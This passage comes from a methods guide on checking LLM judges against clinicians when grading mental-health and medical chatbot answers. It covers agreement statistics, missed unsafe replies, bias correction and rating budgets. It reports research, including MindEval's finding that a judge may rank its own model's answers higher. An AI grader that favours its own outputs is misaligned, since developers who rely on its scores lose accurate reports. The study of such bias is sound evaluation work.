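Judges are also very consistent. Bentley and colleagues ran four judges five times each on the same 90 VERA-MH conversations about suicide risk, and each judge's alpha across its own five runs was between 0.92 and 0.98. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. If it counts giving a crisis-line number as asking about suicide, it will do so for every case and every model, whereas three clinicians would probably not all make the same mistake.

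### How to run the check

The check needs a held-out set of answers that clinicians have graded and that nobody has used to write or adjust the judge's instructions. *MindEval*, for example, gives its judge five conversations with psychologists' scores as a guide, and a team that does this should leave those conversations out of its agreement figures. The clinicians should not see the judge's marks before giving their own, because they may simply accept them.

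At least two clinicians should grade each answer independently, so that the team can compare the grader's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other. A grader that agrees with clinicians 75% of the time is poor if they agree with each other 95% of the time, but about as good as another clinician if they agree 75% of the time. Both rates must be measured the same way, because a panel's majority view is steadier than any one member's and therefore easier to match. The team can compare the grader with each clinician separately, or compare both the grader and a single clinician with the majority of a larger panel.

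*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) took the second approach. Seven physicians decided whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts, and their majority vote was the standard. For summaries from one system, a jury of ten language models reached a kappa of 0.81 with that standard, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap, but the jury was good at this narrow, factual task.

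For each criterion that covers dangerous errors, the team should report the share of unsafe answers the judge catches and the share of safe answers it wrongly flags.

The team should repeat the check whenever the judge, its instructions, the rubric or the kind of answer changes. They can test a new judge on answers that clinicians have already graded, but answers from new models need new clinician grades. In VERA-MH, with GPT-4o as the judge, alpha between judge and clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with the newer Gemini 3. GPT-4o may be better at grading text in its own style, but the clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations, which may have been clearer. There were only 30 conversations per chatbot, but good agreement on one chatbot's answers evidently doesn't guarantee good agreement on another's.

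### Judges that seem to match clinicians

HealthBench's standard judge is GPT-4.1, which decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its macro F1 against physicians is 0.709. F1 measures performance on one label, such as "met". It combines precision (the share of the judge's "met" marks that physicians agree with) and recall (the share of physicians' "met" marks that the judge also gives):

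F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. A perfect judge would score 1. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that marked everything "met" would be right 77% of the time but score only about 0.44. A rough calculation from the physicians' 22% disagreement rate gives a score of about 0.69 for one physician compared with another. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

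VERA-MH's judges also did well overall. Alpha was 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus and 0.77 among the clinicians, though these figures are not like-for-like because only the first uses a consensus. Bentley and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's rating differed from an individual clinician's in 17.2% of 1,350 comparisons, while clinicians differed from each other in 17.0%.

The judges did less well on dangerous replies. The clinicians' consensus was "High Potential for Harm" for 106 ratings, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 82 (77%) and GPT-5.2 identified 90 (85%). Yet Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement of the four judges (alpha 0.82), and GPT-5.2 had one of the lower values (0.78). A team that chose its judge by overall agreement would have chosen Sonnet 4.5, which missed more of these 106 ratings than any other judge.

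When a grader underrates harm, reporting the errors as a percentage of all ratings can make them look rare. GPT-4o gave a milder rating 61 times when a clinician saw high potential for harm. Bentley and colleagues report this as 4.5% of all comparisons, but clinicians gave the high-harm rating only 322 times, so GPT-4o underrated at least 19% of those cases.

GPT-4o was especially poor at spotting the harm of a chatbot diagnosing the user with a specific condition. Clinicians gave 27 of their 270 ratings for AI boundaries (10%) the most serious grade for this reason, while GPT-4o did so for one conversation in 90. On guiding people to human care, GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' consensus more often than it was milder. These tendencies cancelled out across the whole test, where it was harsher than the consensus 25 times and milder 25 times.

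*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case of language models apparently agreeing with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other. A jury of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) scored answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the mean of all nine ratings. Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the answers on the same scales, with at least two clinicians per answer. The table shows the ICCs with the clinicians' ratings. ROUGE-L and BERTScore are simple measures of how closely an answer's text resembles a reference answer.

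| Compared with clinicians | All 56 answers | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Another clinician | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The jury's lead is too small to mean much. The 95% confidence interval around its ICC of 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and the jury did worse than the clinicians on clinical notes. The comparison also favours the jury, because Bedi and colleagues compared it with the clinicians' average rating but compared clinicians with each other in pairs. Both ICCs are for the average of two sets of ratings. The equivalent for single clinicians is about 0.27, which gives an estimated ICC of about 0.51 for a clinician compared with the average of two others, slightly higher than the jury's.

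BERTScore also scored higher than the clinicians overall, although it measures textual similarity and cannot detect whether a dose is dangerous. Passing this test is therefore not good evidence of clinical judgement.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine*, says that 0.47 may look modest but matches the agreement between human evaluators. It adds a test of all seven possible three-model juries from the pool of judges, and the juries' scores had average correlations above 0.85. The choice of models therefore made little difference to the scores, but scores can agree with each other and still be wrong.

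### Why matching clinicians proves little

When clinicians often disagree, a grader can agree with them as often as they agree with each other and still be wrong about the difficult cases. Suppose five clinicians split four to one on every case. Any two of them agree 60% of the time on average, but a grader that always gives the majority view agrees with an individual clinician 80% of the time on average. If only one clinician recognises akathisia when a patient says "I can't sit still", the grader agrees with more of the clinicians if it misses the akathisia too.

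A judge can also agree with clinicians as often as they agree with each other and still make mistakes that they would all recognise. HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5% of cases. When two physicians disagree, any judge agrees with exactly one of them, so a judge that was right on every unanimous case would agree with an individual physician about 89% of the time. A judge that agrees only 77.5% of the time, the same as another physician, must contradict the physicians on about one in seven unanimous cases. A third physician might contradict them as often, but the judge would repeat the same mistakes, whereas mistakes would tend to vary from one physician to another.

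A team should report a language-model judge's agreement with clinicians separately for cases where the clinicians were unanimous and cases where they were split. If three psychiatrists independently called a reply dangerous and the judge marked it safe, the psychiatrists' disagreements on other cases do not excuse that error.

The judge may also share a bias with the model it grades. A chatbot might treat the restlessness in the sertraline message as ordinary anxiety, and a judge trained on similar text might rate that reply as appropriate. In VERA-MH, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 had an alpha of 0.87 with each other, higher than either had with the clinicians' consensus. The two models come from different companies but seem to share some scoring tendencies that clinicians don't. Bentley and colleagues suggest pooling several judges, which should reduce the effect of any one model's biases but can't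 remove a bias they all share.

*MindEval* tested whether judges favour their own answers. When GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, the usual judge, GPT-5's own answers moved up in 72% of conversations, by an average of 1.58 places among 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself slightly lower than Claude had. Without psychologists' scores for the same conversations, it is hard to tell whether GPT-5 ranked its own answers too high or Claude had ranked them too low. The overall rankings changed less. GPT-5's agreed with Claude's on 91% of pairs of models, and Gemini's on 86%.

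### Judging therapy, empathy and safety

*MindEval* compared its language-model judge with four psychologists, who scored 60 simulated therapy conversations involving three models. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of conversation pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

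| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two psychologists (average of six pairs) | 0.24 (range 0.12 to 0.39) | about 62% |
| Judge and one psychologist (average of four) | 0.27 (range 0.16 to 0.42) | about 64% |
| Judge and the psychologists' average | 0.38 | about 69% |

The judge's correlations, which *MindEval* calls strong, are well within the psychologists' range. All three results are still closer to chance than to full agreement, since a coin toss would put 50% of pairs in the same order. When two models talked to the same simulated patient, the judge and the average psychologist agreed on which had done better 67% of the time. Averaging over many patients makes a ranking of models more reliable if the judge's errors are random. It would not correct a consistent bias, such as one towards long replies, but *MindEval* found no simple bias of that kind.

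This comparison provides no evidence about dangerous replies. The benchmark leaves out imminent self-harm and other high-risk situations, and its makers dropped a planned scale for safety and crisis management because the models' behaviour hardly varied on it.

MentalAlign-70k, from *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), is far larger. It uses 1,000 counselling conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies on seven five-point scales, giving 70,000 ratings, and each of four LLM judges did the same. The table shows the range across the judges for four of the scales. The last column is the square root of the average squared gap between a judge's ratings and the experts'.

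| Scale | Judge's average minus experts' | ICC, ignoring strictness | ICC, counting strictness | Typical gap on one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | 0.7 |

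All four judges gave higher average scores than the experts for empathy and safety. On empathy, they ranked the models in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them more than half a point higher. A developer could therefore use the judges to compare models, but not to decide whether a model passes a fixed threshold. Even the order is uncertain, because the confidence interval for GPT-4o's intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.84 runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

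Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before calculating the ICCs, so each ICC compares just nine averages, and a high one can hide disagreement about individual replies. On guidance, the judges ranked the models much as the experts did, but their scores for a single reply typically differed from the experts' by a point or more. Some of that gap comes from the experts' own inconsistency, but it is too large for anyone to rely on a judge's score for one reply.

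The narrow range of safety scores partly explains the safety result, because a narrow range lowers any ICC. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96. Badawi and colleagues conclude that safety-critical scales can't yet be automated reliably. Their data don't show that reliable automation is possible, but a proper test would require more unsafe replies.

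In CounselBench, Li and colleagues gave nine language-model judges the same questions, answers and criteria that mental-health professionals had used. Most gave inflated scores, with many perfect or near-perfect marks for factual consistency. All nine gave the answers the lowest toxicity scores, even where professionals had flagged harmful content. Disagreement among the professionals can't account for this, since their alpha for toxicity averaged 0.72. Li and colleagues also asked the judges to pick out problem sentences and compared their choices with sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. Most judges found none of the toxic or factually wrong sentences.

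The evidence that judges ranked the models wrongly is weaker. Li and colleagues emphasise that every judge rated Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality while the professionals rated it below, but the professionals' averages were effectively tied at 3.26 and 3.28.

Eight judges, given definitions and an example of each fault, then looked for specific faults, such as recommending a medication, in answers to questions that clinicians had written to provoke those faults. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most accurate, at 74%, but a judge that never reported a fault would have scored about the same, because professionals had found the fault in about 26% of answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best F1 for detecting faults, at 0.50, compared with about 0.42 for a judge that reported a fault in every answer. Some of the judges' apparent errors may be the professionals' mistakes, since only one professional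 seems to have checked each answer. These judges are also older than today's leading models, so a team should test its own judge before assuming that it is as weak.

### How 95% agreement can hide half the unsafe answers

This problem is worse when unsafe answers are rarer. Suppose clinicians and an LLM judge grade the same 1,000 replies to messages like the sertraline one, and the clinicians find that 60 are unsafe, for instance because a reply suggests taking half a tablet.

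| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Judge: safe | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 950 of 1,000 replies (30 unsafe and 920 safe), or 95%. It misses 30 of the 60 unsafe replies, so its sensitivity is 50%. A judge that passed every reply would agree with the clinicians on 94%.

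The model's overall score doesn't reveal these errors either. The judge labels 5% of replies unsafe, close to the clinicians' 6%, because the 20 false alarms offset most of the 30 misses. If a developer used the judge to remove unsafe replies from training data, half of them would stay in.

A small random sample would not measure this weakness well. A sample of 200 replies would contain about 12 unsafe ones, so an estimated sensitivity of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±28 percentage points. With 100 unsafe replies, the margin would be ±10 points. The team can collect more unsafe replies by including output from weaker models or by having clinicians write some. Deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than those models make naturally, so the team should report the judge's sensitivity to each kind separately.

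Clinicians need to read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, as well as the ones it flagged. If they reviewed only the flagged replies in this example, they would correct the 20 false alarms but never see the 30 unsafe replies that the judge missed. In a random sample of 200 passed replies, they would find about six unsafe ones, which implies that the judge missed about 28 in total. The judge's true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 37% to 83%, but the clinicians would at least know that it was missing unsafe replies and could read those six to find out why.

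### Correcting the judge's average score

Even an imperfect judge can help to estimate a model's average score if clinicians grade a small random sample. The method is called prediction-powered inference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the paper that introduced it, published in *Science* in 2023 by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. The judge grades a large set of answers. It also grades a smaller set that clinicians have graded, which shows how far its scores are too high or too low. The corrected estimate is:

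corrected average = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's score − clinician's score) on the small set

Suppose the judge grades 2,000 of a model's replies and marks 90% as safe. The judge and clinicians then both grade another 200 replies from the same source. The judge marks 184 as safe (92%) and the clinicians mark 172 (86%), so the judge is too lenient by 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 90% − 6% = 84%.

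*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased and gives its variance. With n replies in the large set and m in the small one, the standard error is:

SE = √(variance of the judge's scores ÷ n + variance of (judge's score − clinician's score) ÷ m)

In the example, the judge passed 16 replies that the clinicians failed and failed 4 that the clinicians passed. The differences between the judge's and clinicians' scores (+1, −1 or 0) have a variance of 20 ÷ 200 − 0.06² = 0.096, and the judge's scores have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is √(0.09 ÷ 2,000 + 0.096 ÷ 200) = 0.023, which gives a margin of ±4.5 points.

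| Method | Estimated share of safe replies | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 replies | 90% | ±1.3 points, ignoring the judge's bias |
| Clinicians alone, 200 replies | 86% | ±4.8 points |
| Judge corrected by clinicians | 84% | ±4.5 points |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is probably too high. The correction removes the bias but is only slightly more precise than using the clinicians' 200 grades alone, because this judge disagrees with them on 10% of replies. If the judge disagreed on only 4% of replies, and was always too lenient when it did, the corrected estimate's margin would be about ±3.0 points. Without the judge, clinicians would have to grade about 500 replies to get the same margin. If the judge disagreed on 20%, the margin would grow to about ±6.3 points, and the team would do better to use only the clinicians'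 average.

The method also works for rubric scores and five-point ratings, so a team could use it to correct the inflated empathy scores that Badawi and colleagues found. The team would need a separate clinician-graded sample for each model, because the judge may inflate one model's scores more than another's. Applying GPT-4o's correction to Gemini 3 could introduce a new error.

The clinicians' sample must be random, or the team must weight it to account for any deliberate selection. A set with extra unsafe replies works well for measuring sensitivity, but using it unweighted would give the wrong correction. The correction also doesn't change individual grades. In the example, the team would know that about 84% of the model's replies are safe, but not which of the replies the judge passed are unsafe.

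## Estimating the cost

Clinicians' time is usually the largest expense in a clinician-labelled dataset. The cost of the ratings is:

rating cost = cases × answers per case × raters per answer × minutes per rating ÷ 60 × hourly rate

total cost = rating cost + recruitment + calibration + adjudication + platform fees + ethics review

A team chooses the first three numbers but has to estimate the minutes and the hourly rate, which vary enormously across published projects.

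### Pay and time in published projects

Published pay ranges from nothing to $200 an hour. The highest rate comes from *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tested models' triage advice and recruited ten physicians through the labelling company Centaur Labs. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a Microsoft study of mental-health conversations, paid its annotators by the session. *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) hired American practitioners with over ten years' experience. At the low end, *ProMedical* (2026) describes its payments to licensed physicians as competitive, but only relative to ordinary text annotation. Two licensed counsellors worked without pay on *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025).

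| Project | Raters | Reported payment | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sense and Sensitivity* | Physicians | By the hour | $200 in the US, $125 elsewhere (reported) |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | Annotators of chatbot replies | $65 per session, median 22 minutes | About $177 (inferred) |
| Hisada and colleagues (JHealthBench-L) | Japanese physicians | About 860,000 yen for about 80 planned hours | About 10,750 yen, or $72 at 150 yen to the dollar (inferred) |
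| Li and colleagues (CounselBench) | Four mental-health professionals | $210 for 5 to 6 hours | $35 to $42 (inferred) |
| *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* | Mental-health practitioners | By the hour | $30 (reported) |
| Hoang and colleagues (PSI-Bench) | People working in mental health or related care | By the hour | $15 (reported) |
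| *ProMedical* | Licensed physicians | $4 per item, about 30 minutes | About $8 (inferred) |
| *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* | Two licensed counsellors | None | $0 (reported) |

The inferred rates are rough because Hisada and colleagues' physicians may have needed more than the planned hours, and Microsoft's annotators may have spent extra time reading instructions. CounselBench's rate applies only to four people hired later to look for specific faults. The paper doesn't state what the 100 main raters were paid.

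A low pay rate may also attract a different kind of rater. Hoang and colleagues recruited through the survey platform Prolific and required raters to have a current job in mental health or related care, a looser requirement than a licence. They made raters scroll through each conversation before answering, and the platform automatically rejected submissions that were much too fast. A team that wants psychiatrists should compare its hourly offer with what they could earn seeing patients.

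Some labour doesn't appear as a payment because members of the research team do it themselves. In Microsoft's study, one of the researchers also rated a conversation for each of 270 combinations of user, intent and chatbot. All of MENTAT's clinicians belonged to the team that published it. A team without clinicians would have to pay outside clinicians for this work.

The time per rating depends mainly on what raters have to do. CounselBench's four later raters each checked 216 answers for a single fault, which took about a minute and a half per answer. The main raters filled in a longer questionnaire, which took a median of about four minutes per answer. *ProMedical*'s physicians needed about half an hour to compare two answers and check them against a detailed rubric.

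A budget should use the mean time rather than the median, because slow raters add more hours than fast ones save. For CounselBench's main raters, the mean is roughly five to six minutes per answer, estimated from the published spread of times, though some slow raters may have left the questionnaire open during a break.

### A budget for 2,000 ratings

CounselBench had 100 questions, four answers per question and five raters per answer, for a total of 2,000 ratings. If each rating took ten minutes and raters were paid $100 an hour, the work would take 333 hours and cost about $33,300. The table varies both assumptions.

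| Minutes per rating | Hours | At $40 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 133 | $5,300 | $13,300 | $26,700 |
| 6 | 200 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | 333 | $13,300 | $33,300 | $66,700 |

The highest figure is more than twelve times the lowest for the same number of ratings. Ten minutes is probably too high for CounselBench's own questionnaire, since about three quarters of its raters were faster, but it would be more reasonable for long conversations. A pilot with a few clinicians can narrow the range for a few hundred dollars.

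The other items are harder to find in papers, so the next table adds invented but plausible figures for them, based on a panel of 20 clinicians and a rate of $50 an hour for the project's own staff.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2,000 ratings, ten minutes each, at $100 an hour | $33,300 |
| Recruitment | Half an hour of staff time for each of 40 applicants | $1,000 |
| Calibration | Two hours for each of 20 clinicians | $4,000 |
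| Adjudication | A senior clinician spends 15 minutes on each of 40 disputed answers | $1,000 |
| Platform | 10% of all payments to clinicians | $3,800 |
| Ethics review | 20 hours of staff time | $1,000 |
| Total | | $44,100 |

These extras add about a third to the rating cost. A larger panel provides a wider range of opinion but costs more to calibrate. Giving 100 clinicians the same two hours of calibration would cost $20,000 instead of $4,000.

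Recruitment can take much more work than estimated in the table. For SAFE-Teen, Mock and colleagues received over 100 applications, interviewed 19 people and hired seven after a paid trial in which applicants wrote and reviewed scenarios. *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* began with six experts and kept two after a pilot and further quality tests. University boards granted exemptions to both CounselBench and *Sense and Sensitivity*, so ethics review may be quick, but a team should allow time in case its board does not grant one.

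If developers release four new models, the team would need another 2,000 ratings to evaluate their answers to the same 100 questions. These ratings would cost another $33,300, even if the team already has its panel. Four such batches a year would cost about $133,000.

### Paying for criteria instead

The alternative is to pay clinicians once to write rubrics and let an LLM judge apply them. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics for assessing clinical notes, or 17.7 minutes each. At an assumed $100 an hour, each rubric would cost about $29.50. A language model wrote rubrics for about two cents each, and the paper reports that using them did not reduce agreement on rankings.

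A usable rubric costs more than two cents if clinicians still have to check it. Hisada and colleagues began with a model's drafts and still planned an hour of physicians' time per case, with 30 minutes for one physician to revise the criteria and 15 for each of two reviewers. The model had flagged some contradictions in the original criteria, but only the physicians noticed criteria that were duplicated or too demanding. The reviewers also graded a model's answer in the same sitting, so they could check the rubric and help test the judge after reading the case once.

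If writing and reviewing each rubric takes an hour of clinicians' time, the rubrics for the 100 questions cost $10,000. With ten criteria per question, judging four models takes 4,000 decisions. Hisada and colleagues list prices of $0.00084 to $0.00586 per decision for commercial judges, so the judging costs between $3 and $23. The team also has two clinicians check the judge on 200 of the 400 answers, with each clinician spending five minutes per answer. This check costs $3,300 and has to be repeated for each batch of new models.

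| | Five clinicians rate every answer | Criteria and a checked LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | None | $10,000 |
| Each batch of four models | $33,300 | About $3,400 |
| Total after one batch | $33,300 | $13,400 |
| Total after two batches | $66,700 | $16,700 |
| Total after five batches | $166,700 | $26,800 |

Clinicians' time makes up almost all of the recurring cost in the last column, so a cheaper judge would save almost nothing. A team short of money will be tempted to skip the checks, because that would save a great deal.

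The comparison also depends on having five raters per answer, each taking ten minutes. A team that needs only average scores could use one rater per answer. At four minutes per answer, rating all 400 would cost $2,700. That is less than the cost of checking the judge, so writing the criteria would never save money. With 1,000 questions, one rater per answer would cost $26,700 per batch, while the check could stay the same size. The criteria would cost $100,000 to write, and the savings would cover that during the fifth batch.

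Most teams cannot afford human rating at a larger scale. Mock and colleagues' judge graded 32,555 conversations. One clinician reading each for ten minutes would need about 5,400 hours, or $540,000 at $100 an hour. To choose and test the judge, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three reviewers for each. That was cheap, but most of the resulting comparisons concerned whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 concerned how good a reply was on a criterion that did apply, an average of fewer than three for each of the 22 criteria.

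### How budgets shape a design

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Sword Health to compare how language models and human therapists conduct a session. The team defined ten therapeutic "moves", such as asking a question, offering an interpretation or planning an action, and five licensed psychologists labelled the therapist turns in 55 conversations. To stay within budget, they labelled only up to the 60th turn of each conversation.

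Five psychologists each labelled all 2,620 turns, making 13,100 decisions in total. Baldo and colleagues report paying fair market rates but give no amount. If each decision took a minute and the psychologists earned $100 an hour, the labelling would cost about $21,800, not counting their training, in which they practised on two other transcripts.

The cap let the team include more transcripts for the same money. This was probably a good trade, since turns within a session resemble each other and a turn from a new session adds more information. But it left the ends of the longest sessions unlabelled, and therapists do more action planning late in a session. The team used an LLM judge to label the rest of its material, so the judge was tested less on the part of therapy where action planning is most common. The model-written conversations that the psychologists labelled all came from Claude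 Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models the study compared.

Using fewer raters per turn would also have reduced the cost. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had ten physicians rate a shared core of 200 items, which was enough to measure agreement across the panel. Two physicians rated each of the other 3,600 items, and the tenth physician broke the tie when they reached no majority. This design required 9,200 item ratings before the tie-breaks, compared with 38,000 if every physician had rated every item.

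If Baldo and colleagues had given 520 turns to all five psychologists and the other 2,100 to two each, they would have needed 6,800 decisions, about half as many as the study used. But they couldn't have run one of their analyses on the turns labelled by only two psychologists, because it counts a move as correct if at least three of the five chose it.

Limits on raters' time also affect which cases a dataset contains. Li and colleagues restricted answers to 250 words and tested only three models in the main study, partly to reduce the raters' workload. They left out questions longer than 500 words. They also dropped topics such as sexuality, LGBTQ issues and religion because these would have needed extensive manual review, so CounselBench can't be used to measure how well a model answers questions on those topics.

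A team can improve cost estimates for its next project by recording hours by task. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 20 evaluators who submitted weekly logs for reviewing cases, ranking, writing rubrics and checking scores. With such records, a team can compare how much it spent on writing criteria and on debating them.

### Costs outside the budget

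The 333 hours in the example equal 400 therapy sessions of 50 minutes. Baldo and colleagues note that mental-health services and their workforce have not kept up with demand, so in some places those hours might otherwise have gone to people on a waiting list. The number of sessions lost depends on who does the rating. A psychologist who labels transcripts in the evening may see just as many patients, while one who gives up a clinic day for $200 an hour will see fewer.

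Reading distressing material also puts a strain on raters. Paying for a ten-minute break in every hour would raise the total from 333 hours to 400 and add $6,700 to the budget, a modest amount for protecting them. But breaks don't remove the strain, and a team that asks five people to read every suicidal message should be able to explain why two would not be enough.

Large panels also make the field depend on the few organisations that can afford them. Writing HealthBench's 5,000 rubrics at 17.7 minutes each and $100 an hour would cost about $147,500. At a minute each, the 60,896 physician decisions analysed in an earlier section would add about $101,500. These are guesses, not OpenAI's actual spending, but few university departments could spend that much on one benchmark. The organisations that can therefore decide which illnesses, languages and kinds of user get a well-tested dataset.

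Smaller teams can adapt evaluation data that larger teams have released. Hisada and colleagues did this for roughly $5,700 in physicians' pay, but they could choose only from conversations that OpenAI had paid for.
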